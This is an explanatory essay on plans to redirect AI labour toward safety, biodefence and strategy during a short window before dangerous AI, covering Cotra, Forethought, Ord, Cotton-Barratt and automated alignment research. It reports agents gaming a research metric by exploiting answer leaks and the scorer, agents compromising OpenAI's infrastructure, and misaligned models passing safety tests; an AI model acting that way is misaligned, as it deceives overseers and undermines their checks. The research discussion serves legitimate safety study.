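Cotra argued that benchmark scores alone would not be a convincing warning, because AI systems keep reaching the top of each test without being able to take over the world. She wanted companies to publish their highest internal scores every three months, even when they had no new product to release. She also wanted to know what fraction of their code changes AI had mostly written and also mostly reviewed, which would show how much authority people had handed over. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come late. She preferred public reports because a small government office might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or persuade others to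 act on it.

Companies have since provided some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it would be to raise the alarm quickly. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that one part of the work drew on internal data that Anthropic provided over about eleven weeks. An investigation of that length would take up more than 40% of a six-month window, though evaluators already inside the company might work faster. Much of the evidence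 that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with good access could disagree about whether to raise the alarm.

The plan also needs AI that is good at more than AI research. Cotra imagined systems that could do little except help the next generation learn from fewer examples. With only such systems, a company might know that an intelligence explosion had begun and still have no labour it could usefully redirect. The host replied that such narrow systems would not be very dangerous themselves. Cotra agreed that the danger might come only at the last stage, when they found a method that quickly produced a general superintelligence.

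Cotra thought it more likely that AI would be useful for many jobs but worse at those that looked less like machine learning. Code gives quick feedback because it either runs or fails. A plan for making ten billion masks can look excellent on paper, but it takes a year of managing factories and staff to find out whether an AI can carry it out.

Cotra proposes using AI's skill at AI research to improve its weaker abilities. Researchers could direct their AI systems to develop better training for biodefence or moral philosophy, or to build software that helps a model do that work. This should work best where people already have a good test of performance. A biodefence system can learn from laboratory results, though some experiments take weeks. Moral philosophy has no agreed test, which is part of the reason AI is weak at it, and adding more AI researchers would not provide one. Making the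 improvements also takes up some of the time before more dangerous systems arrive, and some of the improvements might make AI more dangerous in general.

### Work that has to start earlier

Cotra proposes that people specialise now in the work that AI is likely to be worst at later. Her main example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. Suppose a country wants 300 million reusable respirators and its factories can make 10 million a month, so production will take thirty months. If the country waits until AI is good enough to help, and the window then lasts twelve months, it will have only 120 million when the window closes, unless AI can also get new factories running very quickly. To finish on time, it has to start eighteen months before the window opens.

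AI might also become capable of designing a dangerous virus before it can help much in making equipment that protects people from one. That strengthens the case for starting early, though more for equipment than for vaccines. The same respirator can protect against many airborne diseases, including new ones, whereas a stored vaccine usually works only against the disease it was made for and close relatives. For unfamiliar diseases, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would be more useful than a stockpile of existing vaccines.

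Political preparation can be just as slow. AI might suggest good terms for a treaty, but American and Chinese officials would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Cotra thought it could take years for people even to see such a treaty as a real option. Some of that groundwork has happened since the interview, though a treaty would take much more. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Several current and former heads of AI companies have also expressed support for managing its pace.

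Cotra also urged governments to remove the rules that make it hard for them to use AI. Otherwise, she said, regulators will fall behind companies, like horses and buggies behind fast cars.

### How much labour companies have promised

Cotra thought the plan would most likely fail because companies would not redirect enough labour. A company might have AI systems equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign only the equivalent of 100 to safety. That could be more safety researchers than it had ever employed, but only 0.1% of the total. If the company instead moved half of its AI labour to protective work, and progress slowed as Gan's formula implies, the systems would do about 70,000 researcher-years of that work before the window closed, compared with about 100 at 0.1%. Not all of the extra work would be useful, since people could check only some of it, but better checking alone could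 not make up for assigning so little labour.

Competitors would press an AI company to keep improving its models, and customers would offer money for ordinary products. Cotra added that some leaders might want to use the labour to gain power for themselves. A large company would also find it hard to change direction suddenly. She therefore wanted companies to steadily increase the share of AI labour devoted to safety as their systems improved.

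In 2023, before the interview, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, as Gan notes. The pledge was for a fixed amount, so its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. If OpenAI's computing power has increased tenfold since then, the pledge would come to at most 2% of the new total.

OpenAI's safety costs have also risen. Constantin (2026) reports the company's August estimate that safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. That is considerable, but monitoring makes AI systems safer to use on any task, including capability research, rather than moving their labour to different work.

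Anthropic has published a figure closer to the one Cotra wanted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, safety work used 6% of its AI research computing power during one week of July, and AI-driven research used about 12%. The figures do not show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety. If labour were divided like computing power, 6,000 of Cotra's 100,000 researcher-equivalents would work on safety, sixty times as many as in her example. But the estimate does not commit Anthropic to the same share during an intelligence explosion.

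Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and proposes using the time gained to let risk prevention catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the principles include independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

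A speed limit alone would not determine where the labour goes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while customers receive 51%. IFP would accept a result like this, because it wants companies that cross a danger threshold to move resources either to safety and social resilience or to wider use of existing AI. But Cotra lists ordinary products among the things that could crowd out protective work, so a company could satisfy a rule like IFP's and still do very little of what she proposed.

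In September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed a White House accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Google DeepMind appears to have published neither its current safety share nor a target, and none of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have promised a share of its AI labour for the critical period. In late November, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, was still asking companies to make such a promise, tied to a capability score. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in December that companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI were "nebulous". Even taking those plans into account, he did not think anyone was just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

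A promised percentage would also be difficult to enforce. Cotra thought an agreement between companies to spend half their computing power on safety could break antitrust law, and that a legal requirement would need very skilled inspectors to decide what counted as safety research. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But measuring computing power is easier than deciding whether it is used for safety, since the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

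Dean and Larsen would count any such experiment as capability research, have companies log all their computing jobs, and have outside auditors check the results. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But in their example of a company that has not slowed down, research that doesn't significantly affect capability uses only 4% of computing power. If the error is six percentage points, it could hide the entire safety effort.

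### Buying AI labour from outside

Foundations could pay for protective work that companies neglect. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for people's salaries. Cotra thought most of the grant money might go to AI services or rented chips within a few years.

Anyone redirecting AI labour would first need access to good models. A company far ahead of its competitors might keep its best systems secret and sell weaker ones. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at the start of the critical period, so competition would push them to keep selling their best systems. She was much less sure about later. If AI progress keeps accelerating, the first company to reach each milestone can pull further ahead. Some of the best work already comes from systems that outsiders cannot use, such as the internal model behind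 OpenAI's mathematical results in October.

Outsiders might also be unable to afford the models on sale. A company selling access would have to give up computing power that it could use to train a successor, so it might charge a high price. Cotra suggested that foundations invest in chip makers or other companies whose shares would rise with the price of computing power. If that price tripled, a foundation with $100 million in cash could buy only a third as much as before, but if its investments had also tripled, it could buy the same amount. A foundation could also own chips and rent them out until it needed them, but it would still need an agreement to run the latest models on them.

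Chips may be easier to obtain than models. Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although their share could grow much larger within a few years. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a five-year pledge of computing power for safety research, worth about $50 million a year. That would pay for about 83 researchers to use AI at the median OpenAI researcher's October rate of $2,400 a day, assuming 250 working days a year.

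A foundation might still act too slowly. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually found a possible grant and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, sometimes through as many as four levels. Cotra doubted that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. The host added that donors might hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left.

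Cotra worried most about AI becoming excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. A foundation's staff would then not see the change in their own work, and they would have no extra AI labour to help them make decisions. She wanted foundations to test regularly whether AI could do their grantees' jobs, and to track how much of their money went on AI. She did not yet know how a foundation should approve a billion-dollar grant quickly enough. Donors could perhaps agree in advance on what evidence would release the money, so that they would not have to start debating it once the opportunity arrived.

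## Forethought's rule for what to postpone

Some of the questions on Cotra's list may not need an answer yet. Nobody has to decide this decade how to share out distant galaxies, and by the time somebody does, AI may be able to study the matter far better than people can today. Forethought makes this a general rule in *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), where "punt" means "put off". The essay is about AI strategy, the study of how societies should handle the arrival of advanced AI, which has more open questions than its researchers have time for. Forethought therefore advises them to concentrate on decisions that people will face before AI can help much, even if questions about later periods matter more in the end.

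### Why later work may be so much cheaper

Suppose 200 people work on AI strategy, and ten of them spend a year designing laws for a society that includes superintelligent AI. If AI then gave the field a hundred times its present capacity, the field could do the same work in under five hours, provided it could divide the work perfectly. The ten researchers' year would have saved the field only those few hours. They could have done more good by working on a decision that somebody had to make before the AI arrived, or by helping AI become good at this kind of research sooner.

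What Forethought calls the early period ends a month or two after the same hundredfold increase, measured from today's capacity for strategic research. This leaves a little time for the new capacity to produce results. Forethought roughly guesses that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

The early period ends when AI provides enough help with research, whereas the window closes when AI becomes too dangerous to oversee. If AI became good at strategy early on, people could give it hard questions well before the window closed, but if that happened late, they would have to rely on their own thinking through much of the dangerous part of AI development. Forethought accepts that nobody knows which will happen.

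Five years may already be too long an estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody substantially slowed development. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast is about AI research rather than strategy. If it is right and AI's strategic judgment lags behind, companies could fully automate AI research before the early period ends.

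The argument also assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before the corresponding large ones. If AI jumped straight from its present abilities to superintelligence, people would have no time to return to the questions they had put off.

### Four questions about each job

Deferral means leaving a job until later, more capable AI can do it better or more cheaply. To decide whether to defer a particular job, Forethought's argument suggests asking:

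1. When will somebody have to make the decision?
2. Will much better help arrive before then?
3. Could people reverse a mistake?
4. Would doing the work now make the help arrive sooner, or make it better?

People have to do the work themselves if they must make a decision before AI can help with it. They can usually wait if the help will come first, but they should be surer that it will when a mistake would be permanent. Even when the decision is far off, they have a reason to start now if the work would improve the help.

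For example, suppose an army plans to deploy AI systems next year and has to decide who can give them orders, but good AI advice on military institutions is three years away. A commander who gained sole control of the systems could block any later reform, so somebody needs to work on the rules now. Designing a court system for superintelligent AI can wait, because nobody needs it yet, AI may be able to help design it, and legislators can change a draft that nobody has adopted.

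The test suits research better than jobs with a long fixed delay, such as building Cotra's stockpile of respirators. Coalitions and public support also take time to build, and Forethought partly allows for this by asking which ideas people should already be paying attention to.

### What can wait

Forethought says researchers should assume that a question about a later-stage issue can wait unless they have a specific reason to think it is timely. Showing that the subject is important and that few people work on it isn't enough. But few subjects can be postponed entirely, because most contain some questions that need work soon.

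| Subject | Can mostly wait | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living with superintelligent AI | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| Alignment | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's | Risks from misaligned AI before superintelligence, and better concepts for thinking about alignment |
| Concentration of power | Defences against coups that only very advanced AI would make possible | Nearer-term coups, and checks and balances that AI could weaken |
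| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Limited study of what might happen in the next stage |
| Welfare of AI systems | Exactly how companies should respond to different reports by AI systems about themselves | Decisions and trends that could be hard to reverse |
| Deals with AI systems | Which aims would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal rather than commit sabotage | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear early |

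Early concentration of power is among the clearest cases for acting now. A leader who wants to rule illegally usually needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. If AI takes over most of their jobs, their refusal no longer protects anyone. People have to find such weaknesses before that happens, because whoever benefits from them may be able to block fixes afterwards. Some of Forethought's recent research follows this priority. In October and November 2026, it published work by Stefan Torges on single points of failure in military AI command and on how one person or a small group could gain extreme power.

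Early misalignment also needs to be addressed soon, for a similar reason, and work on it improves the AI help that people are waiting for. Forethought wants researchers to ensure that early AI systems advance human research instead of burying it in "convincing-seeming slop". If they fail, the hundredfold increase in capacity could mostly produce text that doesn't advance research.

### Older arguments about timing

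Much of the reasoning behind the rule comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asks when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. His main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then find that a different risk mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

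Other kinds of work are worth more the sooner people do them. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course early wastes less effort, and early self-improvement gives a researcher longer to use a new skill. Ord also recommends work that increases the labour available later, such as raising money or recruiting. He thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

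That last figure depends on having decades. When Ord was writing, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If recruitment made a field grow by 20% a year, one early recruit would lead to about 95 people after 25 years, but only two or three after five. Recruiting people is therefore a much weaker reason to act early in a short window than it was in 2014. Improving AI's ability to do the work may be a better use of early effort, since developers can copy a capable AI far faster than they can train a person.

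*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to work directly on risks that might come early. Only people already at work can reduce these risks, while many more will have the chance to reduce later ones. If extra work has diminishing returns, each hour does more good on an early problem that will receive little attention in total.

Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for the case in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for the case in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of all the work that people do before they need a solution. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to that total, which gives:

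value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work on later AI ÷ total work on early AI)

The probabilities are the chances that each case occurs, and relevance takes nearsightedness into account. The median estimates from researchers at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. A second model counted only how present work attracts future work, and favoured the later case by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt thought the true ratio was probably between the two models' results.

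These results are sensitive to the last ratio, which the researchers estimated at anywhere from 1.4 to 30. With the other two numbers unchanged, the answer ranges from about 0.5 to about 10. But the formula still shows why Forethought puts so much weight on AI labour. If later problems receive a hundred times as much work as early ones, rather than ten times, work on the early problems becomes about 33 times as valuable as work on the later ones.

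### Tools worth having early

The last of the four questions leads to a list of AI applications that people should try to speed up. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) overlaps heavily with Cotra's list and includes specific tools such as fact-checking systems, automated negotiation and treaty verification.

General AI progress will make many of these applications possible, but someone still has to build them and persuade people to use them. Developers can collect examples of good work for training, create ways to score performance, and write software that helps a model do the task. Others can persuade AI companies to assign computing power to the application, or prepare institutions to adopt it quickly. A group can often do these things without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require a consensus.

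A small speed-up can matter a lot if it changes the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose that in ten months AI will be able to help people design a dangerous virus, and that a system that could detect an outbreak will be ready in twelve. If developers finish the detection system three months sooner, it will be ready a month before the threat arrives, but if they finish it only one month sooner, there will still be a month without protection.

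Forethought expects that extra effort could speed up applications that already attract a lot of money by perhaps only weeks or months, but some neglected ones by many months or even years. Charities would therefore gain little by funding another coding assistant but might make a real difference by funding work on treaty verification. The same reasoning applies within alignment research. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought in November 2026, saw little need to speed up the automation of experiments, because it takes much the same abilities as the capability research that companies are already automating. He saw more value in collecting data and building benchmarks for conceptual research, where progress is hard to score.

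Some of these tools could also do harm. Better coordination could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could set off a race to threaten others. So before speeding up a tool that sounds protective, developers also have to consider who will be able to use it.

Which tools are worth building depends on what AI changes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths:

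- AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion in a world much like today's. In that case, people should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, and can leave most other transformations to superintelligent AI.
- AI transforms the economy first. Society gains experience with AI systems of roughly human ability but may also face mass unemployment and a very different distribution of power, so people need legal frameworks for such systems and ways to keep power balanced.
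- AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. Ambitious cooperation becomes more realistic, but people need ways to tell which systems they can trust and which are misleading them.

Forethought considers the sudden path unusually dangerous and wants to make it less likely by bringing other useful changes forward. It also argues that planners pay this path too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world already transformed by AI. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues weakens this argument. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, governments and most other institutions will have had little time to change, even though AI has already transformed parts of mathematics.

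### Why the greatest danger may come in the middle

To judge whether help will arrive in time, people need some idea of when the danger will be greatest. Cotton-Barratt approaches this through the safety tax, the extra investment in safety that developers need to make to avoid a catastrophe at a given level of capability. AI could reduce the investment needed by doing safety research, and could make that investment easier by helping competitors agree to slow down. Progress in most technologies doesn't change people's ability to make such an investment. For example, better solar panels don't help anyone negotiate a treaty.

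He expects the tax to be fairly low for the first AI systems about as smart as people, because they would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build up independent power, or to secretly run a leading AI laboratory, which takes enormous computing power. An AI could try to influence a company from within, but it would have to stay hidden from staff who were looking for this. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which gives companies reason to doubt their own vigilance.

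The tax should also be lower for very strong superintelligence, if people get that far. Researchers and their AI systems would by then have much more practice at alignment and a better general theory of it. They might know how to build minds that need little supervision. They would also know more about which technical paths were dangerous, so competitors could agree on precautions more easily.

Cotton-Barratt therefore places the greatest danger at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but people are still working out how to align it. Progress may also be most uneven at this stage, because AI might be superhuman at capability research but still poor at the judgment that safety research needs. Earlier, every field still moves at roughly human speed, so none can get very far ahead. Later, AI can probably do every kind of research well, and the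 balance between fields depends largely on where people assign computing power.

Imagine that a company has to spend 10% of its resources on safety at first, 60% during mild to moderate superintelligence and 20% later. Competition prevents it from spending more than 30%, so it can develop AI safely at the beginning and the end, but not in the middle. To stay safe in the middle, it would need AI that halved the resources needed for safety, or an agreement that allowed every company to spend 60%.

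Cotton-Barratt based the shape of this curve on judgment rather than measurement, and he isn't very confident in it. A new kind of AI could make earlier safety methods useless and raise the tax again. Writing for Forethought in November, he still guessed that most of the risk of losing control comes after AI is superhuman even at tasks without a clear score, but he was uncertain enough to recommend some investment against earlier dangers too.

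AI that could help most with conceptual alignment research would need to think well about unfamiliar situations without clear feedback, and so would AI that could plan a sophisticated bid for power. This is a problem for deferral, and it gives a specific reason for Carlsmith's worry that AI may already be dangerous by the time it can help much with safety. But Cotton-Barratt thinks even a modest speed-up could change which of these two kinds of AI comes first.

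### When the help is late or untrustworthy

In response to Forethought's essay, Ord agreed that working on a topic now would be worth little if people could be sure that AI would do a hundred times as much work on it before it was needed. But he doubted that they could often be that sure. The company with the best AI might not do the work, and outsiders might not have access to its systems. AI might remain worse at philosophy than at engineering. People might also need an answer sooner than expected, perhaps because they had to persuade others of it first.

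If there is a 50% chance that AI will do all the necessary work on a topic, and otherwise it will do almost none, work done now keeps about half its value. A researcher who is more than twice as useful on that topic as on anything else should carry on with it. If the chance is 90%, work done now keeps only about a tenth of its value, which is a much stronger reason to switch.

Ord applied the same reasoning to the whole field. If returns are logarithmic, researchers should divide their effort among topics in proportion to the chance that AI will not do the work in time. For example, 100 people might have two equally important topics, one of which AI will certainly not help with in time. If AI has a 50% chance of helping with the other in time, about 33 people should work on that one. Even if the chance is 90%, about nine should.

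Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but thought that the probability could often exceed 90%, particularly for problems that will arise only after enormous technological progress. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. This argument is persuasive for dividing galaxies but less so for alignment or AI welfare, where companies may have to act during the transition. For those topics, Forethought's rule is better used to lower the estimated value of early work than to exclude it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also argues that there is too little evidence to determine when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined efforts around this uncertainty.

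Even if AI arrives in time to help, it could give bad answers. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why automated alignment research might mislead people more than human research does. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they miss. AI errors may not look like human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Strategy has many of the same difficulties, since its predictions often can't be tested before somebody acts on them.

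Reviewing AI research could use up much of the promised increase in capacity. If every ten hours of AI research took a person one hour to review, a hundredfold increase in research would require ten times the field's present staff just for review. Work on how to evaluate strategic research therefore shouldn't wait until AI produces a lot of it.

### Questions that take a long time to think through

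Some research has to be done in sequence because each idea depends on the one before, so adding a thousand researchers may not help. Ord compared this to a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one floor before starting the next. He was less sure of this reason for starting early than of his others, because he didn't know how many years ahead such work needed to begin. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

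Forethought makes an exception for some questions of this kind. One is how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together well. The answer may not matter until much later, but it might require new theory and a long sequence of ideas. Forethought also thinks AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If people develop better concepts now, they could make better use of AI labour later.

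AI may be even less able to shorten the time people need to work out what they value. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) discusses the idea that humanity should think carefully about its values before making permanent decisions about the future. Philosophers once imagined that this might take thousands of years, and some now take seriously the possibility that AI could reduce it to months. Torges replies that AI can speed up learning but not the changes in a person that come from experience and practice. For example, an AI might correctly predict that someone would give up their desire for revenge after years of reflection, but hearing the prediction would not remove the desire.

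If Torges is right, people cannot hand this work to AI later and simply get the answer. They could still keep reflecting after the window for as long as they needed, provided that nobody had made the important choices irreversible, so the urgent job would be to keep those choices open.

### A small investment in questions that can wait

Even when a question can probably wait, Forethought's *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends a quick analysis that produces a first answer, partly in case the judgment about timing is wrong. Ord's calculation supports doing more than this minimum on important topics, unless help is almost certain to arrive in time.

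In October 2026, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse took a first look, for Forethought, at whether the first country or company to expand into space could shut everyone else out. They estimated that setting up a system to shoot down rivals' rockets during launch would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion, and noted that the United States is already pursuing a similarly capable system for missile defence. They gave about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that shutting others out would let it dominate everyone. Decisions about how to divide the galaxies can still wait, but governments may need to decide within the early period whether any one country should be able to control who leaves Earth.

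## Alignment research as the first job

Forethought's rule lets people put off many questions, but most plans for using AI in the window start with alignment research because the other jobs depend on it. Suppose the company with 20,000 AI researchers finishes a new model that is much better at biodefence and treaty design. If its staff can't tell whether the model is safe, they have to keep using the old one or take a serious risk. If alignment research has kept up, they can use the new model for every job, including aligning the next one.

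Carlsmith thinks people should aim for what the alignment researcher Jan Leike has called an alignment MVP, or "minimum viable product". This is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, so people would not have to work out how to align superintelligence by themselves. A safe superintelligence would also qualify as an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could align superintelligence alone, they could therefore also build an MVP and finish the work with its help. The MVP might also help them succeed where they couldn't have done so alone.

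*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* illustrates how much work this could provide with a hypothetical group of 10,000 simulated copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed. They would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work a month. They might start by building a system only slightly more capable than themselves, a problem much like the one human researchers face now.

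Relying on many small steps is also a weakness. Each generation helps people decide whether the next is safe, so one mistake can compromise every later generation. If each decision has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%.

Alignment research suits a short window better than many other jobs do. Most of its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for factories to be built. Carlsmith notes that these experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments.

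The other jobs depend only partly on alignment, because people can check some of the results without trusting the AI. Putting alignment first therefore means giving it priority for AI labour and skilled staff, while work that people can easily check goes ahead.

### What became of the earlier plans

OpenAI adopted this approach in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, the company said it would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan, when both leaders left the company. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has continued to work on automated alignment research.

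Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described a similar plan in *The Checklist* (2024). It includes a stage of "making the AI systems do our homework", in which AI systems that could replace people in any remote job would do much of the safety research. Bowman thought that by the end of this stage, developers would need to have completely solved the central problems of alignment, or a problem almost as hard, such as making AI reliably accept correction.

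Anthropic kept the idea of having AI do alignment research, but the following year it published a less demanding plan for the first automated researchers. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to align them by trial and error. Developers would test a model for misalignment in several independent ways, look for the cause of any warning sign, return to an earlier point in training and try again. This approach largely gives up on finding a principled argument for high confidence that a model is safe. It also relies on the AI being roughly as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects it to start failing when AI reasons much better than people do, and hopes that automated researchers will have helped to find better methods by then.

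The essay acknowledges that repeated trial and error can eventually let a misaligned model pass the tests. If a set of tests misses a misaligned model 5% of the time, and retraining never fixes the real problem, there is about a 64% chance that at least one misaligned model will pass in 20 independent attempts. Developers can try more often if they have many good tests that fail for different reasons, and if they fix the underlying causes rather than retraining until the warnings stop.

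The leading companies still intend to use AI this way. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating alignment research "becomes increasingly important to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe, though some are more explicit than others about a critical period. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks these plans might work. But in a June 2026 interview that Tom Reed summarises, he said there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

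### AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2025, AI mostly did parts of alignment research. Anthropic's Petri, for example, uses an AI to put another model into difficult situations and look for misaligned behaviour. By 2026, agents could take a research problem, propose methods, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model played the part of the people. The agents had to use its unreliable answers to train a stronger model, which had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered:

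gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour. They had much more working time than the two people, so the result shows how cheaply a company can buy this kind of research, not which researcher is better per hour.

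The agents also gamed the metric. In the maths and coding versions of the task, some found patterns that gave away the answers without using the weak model. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring system to work out the answers to individual questions. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they fixed one problem, the agents found new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. As a result, 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new questions.

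The methods only partly carried over to other settings. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on maths and coding problems that the agents had not used during development. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on maths. They then tried a third method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew, but the result shows only that success on small models doesn't guarantee success on large ones.

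In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, all of which people already worry about in deployed models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, they could train a model for about half an hour on one chip, send it for scoring, and use the results to plan the next attempt. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

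For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the agents had closed. They combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but a geometric mean gives it nothing. The best methods achieved these results:

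| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
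| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
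| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The agents worked on different models for different faults, so the rows don't show precisely which faults are hardest to fix. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model even on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and Petri measured less of the targeted behaviour in almost every case.

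For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the faults, no human idea improved the score without making the model less capable.

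Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for their experiments, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. At that price, a company can afford to have agents try many ideas that a human researcher wouldn't have time for.

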